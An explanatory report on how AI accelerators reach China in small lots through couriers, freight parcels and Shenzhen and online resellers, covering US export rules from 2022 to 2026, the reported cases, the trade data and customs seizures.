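# Small-volume smuggling of AI chips by couriers and online resellers

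## What is small-volume chip smuggling, and which rules does it break?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones: the A100, released in 2020, its successors the H100 and H200, and the newer B200 and B300. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send such chips to China, but many arrive without one. Some come by the thousand, inside servers that companies order under false pretences. Others come a few at a time, in luggage and small parcels, and go to shops in electronics markets and sellers on Chinese shopping sites. It is uncertain how much computing power moves in these small lots, and whether checks built into the hardware, such as location verification, would reveal it.

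### What counts as small

In small-volume smuggling, individuals or small shops move one to a few dozen accelerators at a time, with no front company placing bulk orders. Typically, a broker finds chips abroad, matches them with a buyer in China and arranges transport, and a courier carries them over the border. A reseller, meaning a shop or online account that may or may not hold its own stock, deals with the end buyer. One person can fill several of these roles.

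The trade began soon after the controls did. In a Reuters report that Asia Financial carried in 2023, ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China said they could easily get small numbers of A100s at a time. The chips mainly came from surplus stock that reached the market after Nvidia shipped large quantities to big American firms, or from imports through companies incorporated in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Reuters could not estimate how many chips were entering China.

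In bulk diversion, front companies, false end users or insiders move hundreds or thousands of accelerators, often as complete servers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, compiles the publicly alleged cases. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through company. Epoch AI estimates that amount at about 80,000 chips.

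Many cases fall between these extremes. A merchant in Shenzhen on the same list handled 60 A100s, which is more than a few dozen. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The vendors who told Reuters they imported through a Singaporean or Indian company were using a corporate intermediary, though only for small quantities.

A shop may also sell single chips that someone else smuggled in bulk. A buyer in Shenzhen has little means of telling whether a card crossed the border in a suitcase or in a consignment of hundreds. Epoch AI is unsure how much of the Chinese distributors' supply comes from large operations and how much from a network of small-scale smugglers. Small-volume smuggling therefore has to be defined by the quantity carried across the border, and the number of small sales doesn't measure it.

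### Cards, modules, baseboards and servers

Manufacturers sell accelerators as cards, modules, baseboards and complete servers. A card plugs into a standard slot in a workstation or server. A module is a processor with its memory on a small board, and it works only when mounted on a baseboard. A baseboard holds up to eight modules and the high-speed wiring that connects them. A complete server adds general-purpose processors, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia has sold the A100 and the H100 both as cards and as modules, so "an H100" in an advertisement can mean either. A buyer with an ordinary server can use a card right away but can't use a loose module. The smallest of these products fit in a courier's backpack, while a complete server can be too heavy for one person to carry.

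Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI converts them by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip performs per second. An A100 comes to a little under a third of an H100 on that measure, so the college student's six A100s come to about 1.9 H100e. (One of Epoch AI's two tables lists the six as H100s, but a total of 1.9 fits only A100s.) A B200 comes to roughly two and a half H100s, judging by Epoch AI's totals for cases in which B200s made up a known share. The unit ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two lots with the same H100e can differ a good deal in usefulness.

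### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls. According to the Reuters report, the US government ordered Nvidia in September 2022 to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to mainland China and Hong Kong. In October, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which placed controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, so building a chip into a server does not exempt it.

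Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. One criterion in the 2022 rule was interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had reduced it in the A800. BIS dropped that criterion in October 2023, effective 16 November (National Law Review, 2023). PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* reported that the revised rule covered the A800 and even a gaming card, the RTX 4090.

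Nvidia next designed the H20 to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had reversed course and assured it of licences, as TweakTown reported in *US government greenlights NVIDIA selling GPUs to Chinese customers*. China then restricted H20 imports.

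On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, with a 25 percent payment that would go to the United States (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed licence applications for China under a presumption of denial, which made refusal almost certain, according to the law firm Fenwick. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Exporters still need a licence.

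A chip qualifies for this easier treatment only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is essentially the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A B200 has about two and a half times that, far over the limit, so applications to send one to China still face a presumption of denial.

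The January rule does not help couriers. Carrying an H200 from Singapore to Shenzhen in a suitcase is as unlawful under US rules as it was in 2025, because case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumes denial for re-exports from third countries. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the recipient must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. These are conditions for large, documented sales, and BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

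The latest change, in November 2026, deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats, so a handful of cards falls far below the threshold.

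Another part of the rule, which matters more for small lots, adds a licence requirement for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to roughly 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Previously, a shop in Singapore with no Chinese parent company could generally receive an H100 without a licence, and the violation began when somebody sent the chip on to China. Now the delivery to the shop also needs a licence, as does a transfer between owners within Singapore. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on supply.

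### Gaming and workstation cards

The controls are based on performance, so they cover some products that Nvidia does not market for data centres. The limit for a consumer card is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. An A100 scores about 5,000, and an H100 scores more than three times the limit. BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so the controls can cover smaller processors with a lower TPP.

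The RTX 4090 exceeds the 4,800 limit, so Nvidia made a reduced version, the 4090D, that falls below it. Its successor, the RTX 5090, also exceeds the US thresholds, and Nvidia cannot officially sell it in China, according to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*. US rules barred the reduced version of that card, the RTX 5090 D, soon after its launch. Nvidia cut the design down again, and China then refused import permits for that version, as Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* reports.

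The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, very probably falls under the controls as well, though the evidence is weaker than an official classification would be. Nvidia builds it around the same processor as the RTX 5090, with more of its computing units switched on, and has offered Chinese customers a separate model, the 6000D. A parcel of high-end graphics cards can therefore break the same rules as a parcel of H100s, even though gamers and design studios buy such cards openly in most of the world.

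### Who breaks the law, and where

The licence requirement depends on the chip and its destination, and applies even to a single card. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite the US government's summary that "the law follows the goods", meaning that foreign firms and individuals who resell accelerators are liable under US export rules. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller has sold a chip on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert it. They must ask questions when a transaction shows suspicious signs, and they may not avoid knowledge by declining to look.

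Reuters reported in 2023 that buying or selling high-end American chips was not illegal in China, and Epoch AI wrote the same of export-controlled chips in April 2026. US rules require a licence even for a transfer within China, so a sale in Shenzhen can be an offence under American law but legal under Chinese law. American authorities can fine a foreign seller on their own initiative, but to put one on trial they need an arrest and usually an extradition. A shopkeeper who never leaves China runs little risk of arrest or extradition. The vendors who spoke to Reuters still asked for anonymity because the imports broke US restrictions, and they also wanted to avoid the attention of Chinese authorities.

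Beijing also restricts some of these chips. It has told its largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX PRO 6000D, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. Such orders restrict imports and large companies' purchases, but they do not ban reselling a card that is already in the country.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, and they treat Macau in much the same way. Sending an accelerator to Hong Kong without a licence therefore breaks US law before anyone carries it over the boundary to Shenzhen. Singapore counts as a separate destination, and sending a chip from there to China is a re-export that needs US permission. The onward shipment may not break local law in Hong Kong or Singapore, because other governments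 do not have to enforce controls that the United States has adopted alone.

Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced controls in 2025 on the movement of high-performance chips of US origin, and re-exporting them now requires a permit under its Strategic Trade Act. On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with AI chips, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country, and confiscated them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. A shipment of that size is bulk diversion, but the permit requirement lets Malaysian officers stop outgoing controlled chips under their own law, without waiting for an American case.

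## How do couriers and small parcels get chips into China?

A traveller with a few chips in a suitcase leaves much less paperwork than the servers found in Malaysia, which officers could compare with a cargo declaration. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal described one such trip after speaking to the courier.

### The student from Singapore

In the autumn of 2023, a 26-year-old Chinese student travelling home from Singapore packed six Nvidia accelerators, each about the size of a Nintendo Switch games console, with his personal belongings (Tom's Hardware, *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*). People he knew from college had asked him to take them (Inside Telecom, *China Secretly Smuggling Nvidia's AI Chips*). He cleared customs in Singapore, and Semafor reports that he was pleased to have helped his country and earned some extra money.

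Retellings of the case differ on whether the $100 a chip was his pay or the value he declared to customs. The second reading would mean that he had shown the chips to officers and lied about the price. Semafor reports that he received $600 for carrying six chips, and Inside Telecom also describes $100 a chip as his pay. Both outlets rely on the Journal's article, so neither independently confirms the other, but the $100 was very probably his fee.

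The chip model is harder to determine. Semafor gives only the chips' value, tens of thousands of dollars each, which could fit an A100 or an H100. Epoch AI's estimate of their computing power suggests they were A100s. Tom's Hardware does not specify whether the student carried plug-in cards or bare modules. The student most likely carried six A100s, but this is unconfirmed.

At Semafor's valuation, the six chips were worth more than $100,000, so the student earned about half a percent of their value or less. It is unclear whether other couriers work for so little, since he was doing a favour for acquaintances on a trip he was already making. A broker who needs regular deliveries might have to pay more.

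### From a foreign seller to a Chinese buyer

Someone must first obtain the chips abroad, for example from surplus stock or through a company in a third country. Reuters examined Chinese tender documents, and the suppliers it identified did not include Nvidia or any Nvidia-approved retailer, according to 444's *A kínai hadsereg az amerikai tiltás ellenére is hozzájut a fejlett nyugati* (2024), a Hungarian summary of the investigation. The chips had therefore changed hands at least once outside Nvidia's sales network.

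People in the United States who buy chips for export probably run the greatest legal risk. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that federal authorities arrested four men over shipments from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. According to Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, the alleged shipments included at least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten HP supercomputers. Prosecutors say the group used a front company, Janford Realtor, and that money for its suppliers was wired from China. One supplier, in Huntsville, allegedly received $2 million.

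This case involved a front company and hundreds of chips, so it was bulk diversion. The charges are still relevant to smaller deals because prosecutors charged a supplier as well as the agents who arranged the exports. Someone in America who knowingly sells a dozen chips to a courier's broker could face the same smuggling and conspiracy charges.

A buyer in Singapore who lies, typically to the seller, about where chips will go can commit fraud even if sending them to China breaks no local law. Prosecutors there brought fraud charges in an Nvidia chip case in early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

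The main danger after the purchase is commercial, because whoever paid for the chips loses them if officers seize the luggage or the courier disappears. The student was carrying goods worth perhaps two hundred times his fee, so the owner had to trust him. That may be why the request came through people he knew, though one case isn't enough to establish how brokers usually recruit.

The courier takes on the legal risk of carrying the chips across the border. The United States could prosecute only if the courier were arrested, so the more immediate threat is from customs officers at either end of the trip, who enforce local law.

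Once the chips are in China, a reseller or broker passes them to the customer. At the time of the Journal's report, more than 70 distributors advertised what they said were Nvidia products, and Semafor notes that buyers could usually get them within weeks. That wait suggests that some sellers found the chips only after taking an order.

A much larger contract can also include a few restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes often buy restricted chips as part of orders that cover many products and vendors. Regional resellers without Nvidia's authorisation often handle these deals. In one such deal, a state-owned institute bought four A100s through a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised as a distributor. The contract doesn't show how the chips entered the country, so they may have arrived in a suitcase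 or as part of a larger shipment.

The end buyer bears the technical risk. Maruccia quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. If a card arrives damaged or fails after a month, the buyer depends on whatever guarantee the reseller offers.

### Why the form of the product matters

Nvidia sells its most powerful chips in forms too large for couriers to carry in luggage, and the company has cited this to cast doubt on reports of smuggling. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic warned of sophisticated operations that moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed such accounts as "tall tales" and ridiculed the idea that people smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics"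 in fake baby bumps or alongside live lobsters.

Servers are large and heavy, but the A100, H100, H200, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are all available as single plug-in cards. Each card is about the size of a games console, and one person can carry several.

Nvidia makes the B200 and B300, by contrast, as modules for baseboards and larger systems. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the B200 was the most widely available Nvidia chip on the Chinese black market. According to PC Gamer's account of that investigation, distributors sold it in racks "about the size of a large suitcase", with the components and software to connect it to a data centre.

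Offers of the B300 follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes a company in Foshan that advertised the chip to Russian customers in September and October 2026. One advertisement offered a single eight-chip server, and another offered 80 such servers. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, could not confirm that the company had ever shipped restricted chips, so they are evidence of the form in which sellers offer the B300 but not of deliveries.

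A server the size of a suitcase weighs far more than a packed suitcase. The GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 chips of the B300's generation, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to the Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. That is about 21 kilograms per chip, including its share of the frame and other equipment. At the same ratio, an eight-chip server would weigh around 170 kilograms. This is only a rough guide because eight-chip servers have a different design, but even half that weight would be too much for a traveller's luggage.

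Baseboards fall between cards and servers in size. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each, according to The Wire China. It told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics firm collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina. Hao Global ordered dozens of baseboards at once and used commercial freight, though a single baseboard would count as a small lot by number of chips.

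Even Nvidia's largest products have reached China, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed they were too big to smuggle. The Business Times reports that Bloomberg reporters later found the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 in documents that a Shanghai company had filed to secure a loan. In a public warranty database, the number matched a rack made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The rack is too large for hand luggage, and how it reached Shanghai is still unclear.

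The courier trade is therefore largely confined to the H200 and weaker chips. This limits how much computing power it can deliver, because a single shipment of newer products provides much more. A server with eight B200s supplies about 20 H100e by Epoch AI's measure, roughly as much as ten trips like the student's.

### Small shipments in the trade data

Companies also send AI chips in small lots as ordinary freight, and these shipments can appear in customs records. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, used these records to identify 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The exports were worth about $13.4 million in total.

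That makes an average of $268,000 per shipment, but one importer skews the average. Profit New Limited, of Hong Kong, accounted for $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That leaves $4.7 million for all the other days. If the $8.7 million was a single shipment, the other 49 average about $96,000. If it was ten shipments, the other 40 average about $118,000. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, either amount would buy a handful of H100s or somewhat more of the cheaper A100s.

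Most of the 50 shipments could therefore be small parcels, and if the remainder includes a few more large ones, the typical value would be even lower. The $8.7 million isn't small-volume trade, even if the importer received the goods in several boxes. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was stocking up before the United States tightened its controls in April 2025.

The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s on the same routes, worth $642,060 in total, or about $107,000 each. In July and October 2024, a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, sent shipments of eight and 16 A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong. The group traces both companies to a Shanghai-listed electronics manufacturer in Suzhou.

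These lots are as small as some a courier might carry, but the people behind them had a corporate group with offices in several countries. ELB International is also one of the two importers that dominate the Hong Kong side of C4ADS's data, so the two investigations probably overlap and their totals should not be added together.

Two consignments from Malaysia had less clear labels. The logistics firm United Despatch Agent exported them by air to a company in Chengdu in February and March 2025. One label read "A100 GPU baseboard". All Eyes on Wagner takes this to mean a complete A100 card, although the term normally refers to the board that carries several modules. The other label described an H100 as a GeForce, Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The group suspects deliberate obfuscation, but the label still named the H100, so it could also have been a clerk's mistake.

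All Eyes on Wagner could identify neither the Malaysian supplier nor the Chengdu buyer beyond its name and address. The forwarder's name is on the export record, but the people who bought and sold the chips remain unidentified. An investigator tracing such a parcel has to start with the forwarder, which may have known little about the parcel's contents.

Weaknesses in trade data also affect any count of small parcels. According to Tom's Hardware, some high-value entries in the C4ADS data lack a weight, a freight cost or an insurance value, so they don't show whether the goods filled a box or a pallet. Part of the value comes from AD102 processors, which Nvidia uses in the RTX 4090 and other graphics cards. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam can have an innocent purpose even if the chips later go on to Hong Kong.

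The same trade routes carry complete servers. During an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and also sent out similar hardware.

C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. The gap is much wider for couriers, because an undeclared suitcase creates no trade record. The 50 shipments therefore can't be used to estimate what travellers carry.

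### What customs officers have seized

English-language reports from 2025 and 2026 contain no clear case of Chinese or Hong Kong customs officers seizing AI accelerators from a traveller, though Chinese-language notices may record some. Even if there were no seizures at all, that could mean either that couriers are rare or that officers seldom look for these products.

Hong Kong officers do catch people with other electronics. In July 2026 they found about 225,000 chips in a private car leaving for the mainland at Shenzhen Bay, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026). The chips were worth about 6.25 million Hong Kong dollars, or 28 Hong Kong dollars (less than four US dollars) each, so they were cheap components, not accelerators. Officers arrested the driver and his passenger, and authorities charged them with attempting to export unmanifested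 cargo. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison and a fine of 2 million Hong Kong dollars.

That offence does not depend on American export controls, so someone who drives undeclared accelerators from Hong Kong to Shenzhen could face the same charge. Graphics hardware was also contraband before those controls existed. In 2021, Hong Kong customs seized 300 Nvidia cards made for cryptocurrency mining (Law, 2021, *Hong Kong Customs Seize 300 NVIDIA CMP 30HX Mining GPUs During Bust*).

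Malaysia's seizures involved complete servers in air cargo. On 15 October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million) that were falsely declared as electronic components, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Customs suspects the same network was behind the 72 servers found in June, which were worth about $13 million according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Each shipment was worth roughly a hundred times as much as the student's six chips.

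Beijing restricts American AI chips to help domestic producers, but Tom's Hardware cites multiple reports that the authorities often ignore grey-market and black-market imports. In 2026 they also granted official exceptions to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A courier who brings a few cards into China may therefore be at less risk from these restrictions than from being questioned about undeclared goods.

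## Who sells the chips inside China, and are the listings real?

Journalists looking for smuggled chips inside China usually start in Huaqiangbei, an electronics district of Shenzhen near the boundary with Hong Kong. Its market stretches for about half a mile. Ana Swanson of the New York Times said in an interview for Marketplace's *Inside China’s “superchip” black market* (2024) that she saw computers, Apple watches and robot waiters there. Since 2023, reporters from several news organisations have asked shopkeepers there for AI chips and searched Chinese shopping and social media sites, and they have received many offers but seen far fewer chips.

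### What reporters found in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Reuters visited SEG Plaza, a skyscraper in the district with ten floors of small electronics shops. The shops did not advertise AI chips, but reporters found sellers by asking discreetly, according to Inquirer Business' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). Two vendors told reporters in person they could supply small numbers of A100s. Of the ten vendors Reuters interviewed, only one could also get H100s, which had been on the market for about three months.

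The reporters found more sellers online. One electronics procurement website listed about 40 sellers of A100s, most of them in Huaqiangbei. Other offers appeared on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, on Xiaohongshu, an app similar to Instagram, and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

Reuters doesn't describe seeing a chip, but its clearest example of a completed sale came from Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whose department had bought four A100 cards from local vendors for research. Reuters doesn't say whether the department bought them before or after the US government's September 2022 order, so the cards may have reached Hong Kong legally.

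In *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post report from the same month, Pan and Deng interviewed a Shanghai semiconductor engineer who sourced smuggled chips. They described him as one of "thousands of unofficial intermediaries" working for Chinese technology firms. These intermediaries were looking for chips, and many may never have held any. Pan and Deng also found vendors offering Nvidia products on Douyin, but it was difficult to verify whether the vendors could get an A100 or H100.

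A year later, The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) offered stronger evidence. Its reporters contacted 25 of the more than 70 distributors they had found advertising online. These distributors posted offers in industry chat groups, in online directories of electronics suppliers, on Taobao and on Xianyu, Alibaba's site for second-hand goods. Many also had shops in cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing. Many of the sellers the Journal verified said they could get dozens of high-end chips a month.

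The Journal confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and reviewed transaction records, customs filings and photographs of chips, but some details rest on a seller's word. Customs filings showed that a Shenzhen merchant had received 20 Nvidia processors from Singapore and 40 from an exporter in Taiwan. The filings did not include the model, but the merchant told the Journal that the processors were A100s. These are evidently the 60 A100s in Epoch AI's list of cases.

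The Journal also interviewed the broker behind the student's six chips, a man in Singapore known as "Brother Jiang". He obtained chips through contacts at distributors and at companies that assemble computer systems in Southeast Asia. His clients included AI companies, research institutions and chip resellers, and he said he avoided big orders because they would be too conspicuous. By his account, some of the resellers' supply arrived in small lots, sometimes carried by an individual and sometimes sent as declared freight.

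In August 2024, The New York Times described a market with much larger deals. The newspaper found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, quote one vendor who said he could order chips for delivery in two weeks. Another business owner said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the $103 million delivery with his supplier. This is stronger evidence than an advertisement, but weaker than a customs record or a buyer's confirmation.

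The investigation also drew on interviews with more than 85 current and former US officials, executives and industry analysts, but most of what the reporters learned about the market itself came from a short visit. Swanson told Marketplace that quite a few vendors said they made regular deliveries.

The investigations do not show how fast the number of sellers grew. Reuters counted accounts on one website, the Journal counted distributors across several sites and chat groups, and the Times looked mainly in one city. The rise from 40 sellers to more than 70 could come entirely from a wider search.

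### What reporters found in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the trade had shifted towards complete servers. A Journal report from that March, published in Mint as *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia’s newest AI chips, defying US curbs*, describes how middlemen who had sometimes used couriers gave way to a network that could handle paperwork, foreign payments and bulky freight. One Shenzhen vendor, James Luo, had an order from a customer in Shanghai for more than a dozen servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The Journal saw the contract and records of a deposit of about $3 million, but Luo still had to ship the servers, so the documents do not prove delivery.

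Small traders continued to operate. In July, the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that sellers openly advertised H100s, H200s and RTX 5090s, all of which exist as single cards, on Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Online groups matched hundreds of traders with data centre suppliers. The newspaper also saw pictures and videos of packaging and installation that showed the logos of server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus.

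*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) is the written version of an August 2025 film by Gamers Nexus, an outlet that covers computer hardware for gamers. The crew spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, users, trading companies and repair shops. The outlet's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, also lists suppliers and fixers. Several people answered the same question with a Chinese idiom about opening one eye and closing the other, which means turning a blind eye.

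Each person interviewed led the crew to at least one other, until the crew had followed the trade from smuggler to user. This method is good for learning how the participants deal with each other, but it cannot show how many sellers there are or how typical these ones were, because people tend to introduce their own contacts. One interviewee, a Chinese citizen in the United States, bought graphics cards, removed the processors and shipped them to Chinese companies. The crew also found a stock of cards that the controls now cover. Their owner, a professor, insisted that he had obtained them legally, so restricted chips in China are not always smuggled.

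In November 2026 a Washington Post correspondent went to Huaqiangbei to look for Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, a seller named Wu was reluctant at first, but made a few calls and quoted about $3 million for a server with eight B300s. Other sellers there quoted similar or slightly higher prices.

The Post's journalists could not verify that any of these servers were available. They did see RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards, according to a Bulgarian summary, Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, though the summary doesn't give the number of cards or shops. Both models are plug-in cards, the form that best fits the courier trade.

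Wu said his chips came from Hong Kong and that he did not know where they had been before. Another seller, Jason Cheng, said his clients included Russians and Iranians, and Tom's Hardware reports that such buyers fly to China to make their purchases. If they take the hardware home, some of the chips listed in Shenzhen leave the country again and add nothing to China's computing power.

Later that month the New York Post reported on Douyin videos advertising B300 servers. One account, "Compute Sisters", showed two young women with a server that supposedly held eight of the chips. *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, describes a video of a creator in work gloves handling servers in a warehouse. Another Douyin seller claimed that buyers were queueing. The Hindustan Times reports that the New York Post could not verify the offers, and that people familiar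 with the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

A chip trader also told the newspaper that supplies would run out in two or three months. The prediction was plausible because the US government had just tightened its rules, and Nvidia had reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. But a trader benefits if customers believe they must buy quickly.

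### How a sale works

A sale usually starts when a buyer contacts a shop or online account, and the seller may then have to find the chips. Wu had to call his suppliers before quoting a price. Most of the sellers the Journal contacted in 2024 took preorders, and some said they could deliver larger quantities within one or two weeks. Others said they had up to dozens of chips in stock, in the original wholesale packaging.

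Shops may keep this stock off-site. According to The Insider, traders told the Washington Post that they stored chips in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and showed them only after the buyer had paid in advance. Chips stored in Hong Kong still have to cross the boundary to reach a mainland customer, and a courier could carry a few cards.

Payment terms differ. Luo's customer placed the deposit in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the seller meets agreed conditions. The Financial Times found in 2025 that buyers tended to collect the products on the spot, after checking that they were genuine. Sellers in the Washington Post's account wanted money before showing anything. Inspecting a card first is safer, because a buyer who pays a stranger beforehand may lose the whole deposit. The accounts come from different years and concern different products, so they don't establish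 that prepayment has become the norm.

Sellers also have reason to be cautious, because moving a server out of storage for every curious visitor would be expensive and would expose the stock to theft or to the authorities. An honest seller might therefore ask for a deposit before showing a server, as a swindler would, so the request is only weak evidence of fraud.

Guarantees vary by seller. In 2023, vendors told Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong startup Pantheon Lab, that the two to four A100 cards he was negotiating for would come with no warranty or support. By 2024 some sellers offered a three-year guarantee that covered repairs and replacement of defective products. Nvidia was not involved, so the guarantee depended on the seller staying in business. Buyers told the Journal they were still uneasy about unofficial service.

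### What a listing proves

An online listing does not prove that the seller has the chip, or even that the chip exists yet. Tom's Hardware's *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated* noted that some Chinese companies were already advertising the B300 in August 2025, months before its expected release. Those sellers may have expected to receive it later, but none could have had it in stock.

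Fraud is well documented for gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a card with a piece of plastic in place of the processor. A hardware shop owner known as Brother Zhang examined it and found that the memory didn't work either. He also exposed fake RTX 4080 cards from Xianyu, according to King of Computer Media's *Failed Challenge to Spot the Flaw!* (2026).

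There is much less evidence about data centre accelerators on Xianyu. The Journal named the site as one place where distributors circulated product information, but it did not say how many used it or whether any of the sales it verified began there. The fake gaming cards show that buyers on the site can be cheated, but not how many of its A100 listings are false.

The Journal judged that it would be nearly impossible to copy either the appearance or the performance of Nvidia's best chips, and experts told the Times something similar about counterfeiting at scale. But a swindler can collect a deposit and disappear without making a convincing copy.

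Vendors warned Reuters in 2023 that it had become common to sell refurbished chips as A100s. Swanson likewise thought that some of the chips in Shenzhen might be refurbished older Nvidia products. Used hardware is also traded legitimately. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that companies were rebuilding second-hand A100s and H100s into custom machines. An A100 on a second-hand site may have entered China before the controls began, so it was not necessarily smuggled. An H100 is more suspicious, because the controls took effect before Nvidia could ship any to China.

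Many sellers are middlemen with no stock. A source in Shenzhen's technology industry told the New York Post that anyone who claims on the messaging app WeChat to have chips in stock is only a middleman, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*. The same article retells a story from the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* about a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen after hearing that someone was selling B300s. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby of a building, asked around, and learned that they were all middlemen.

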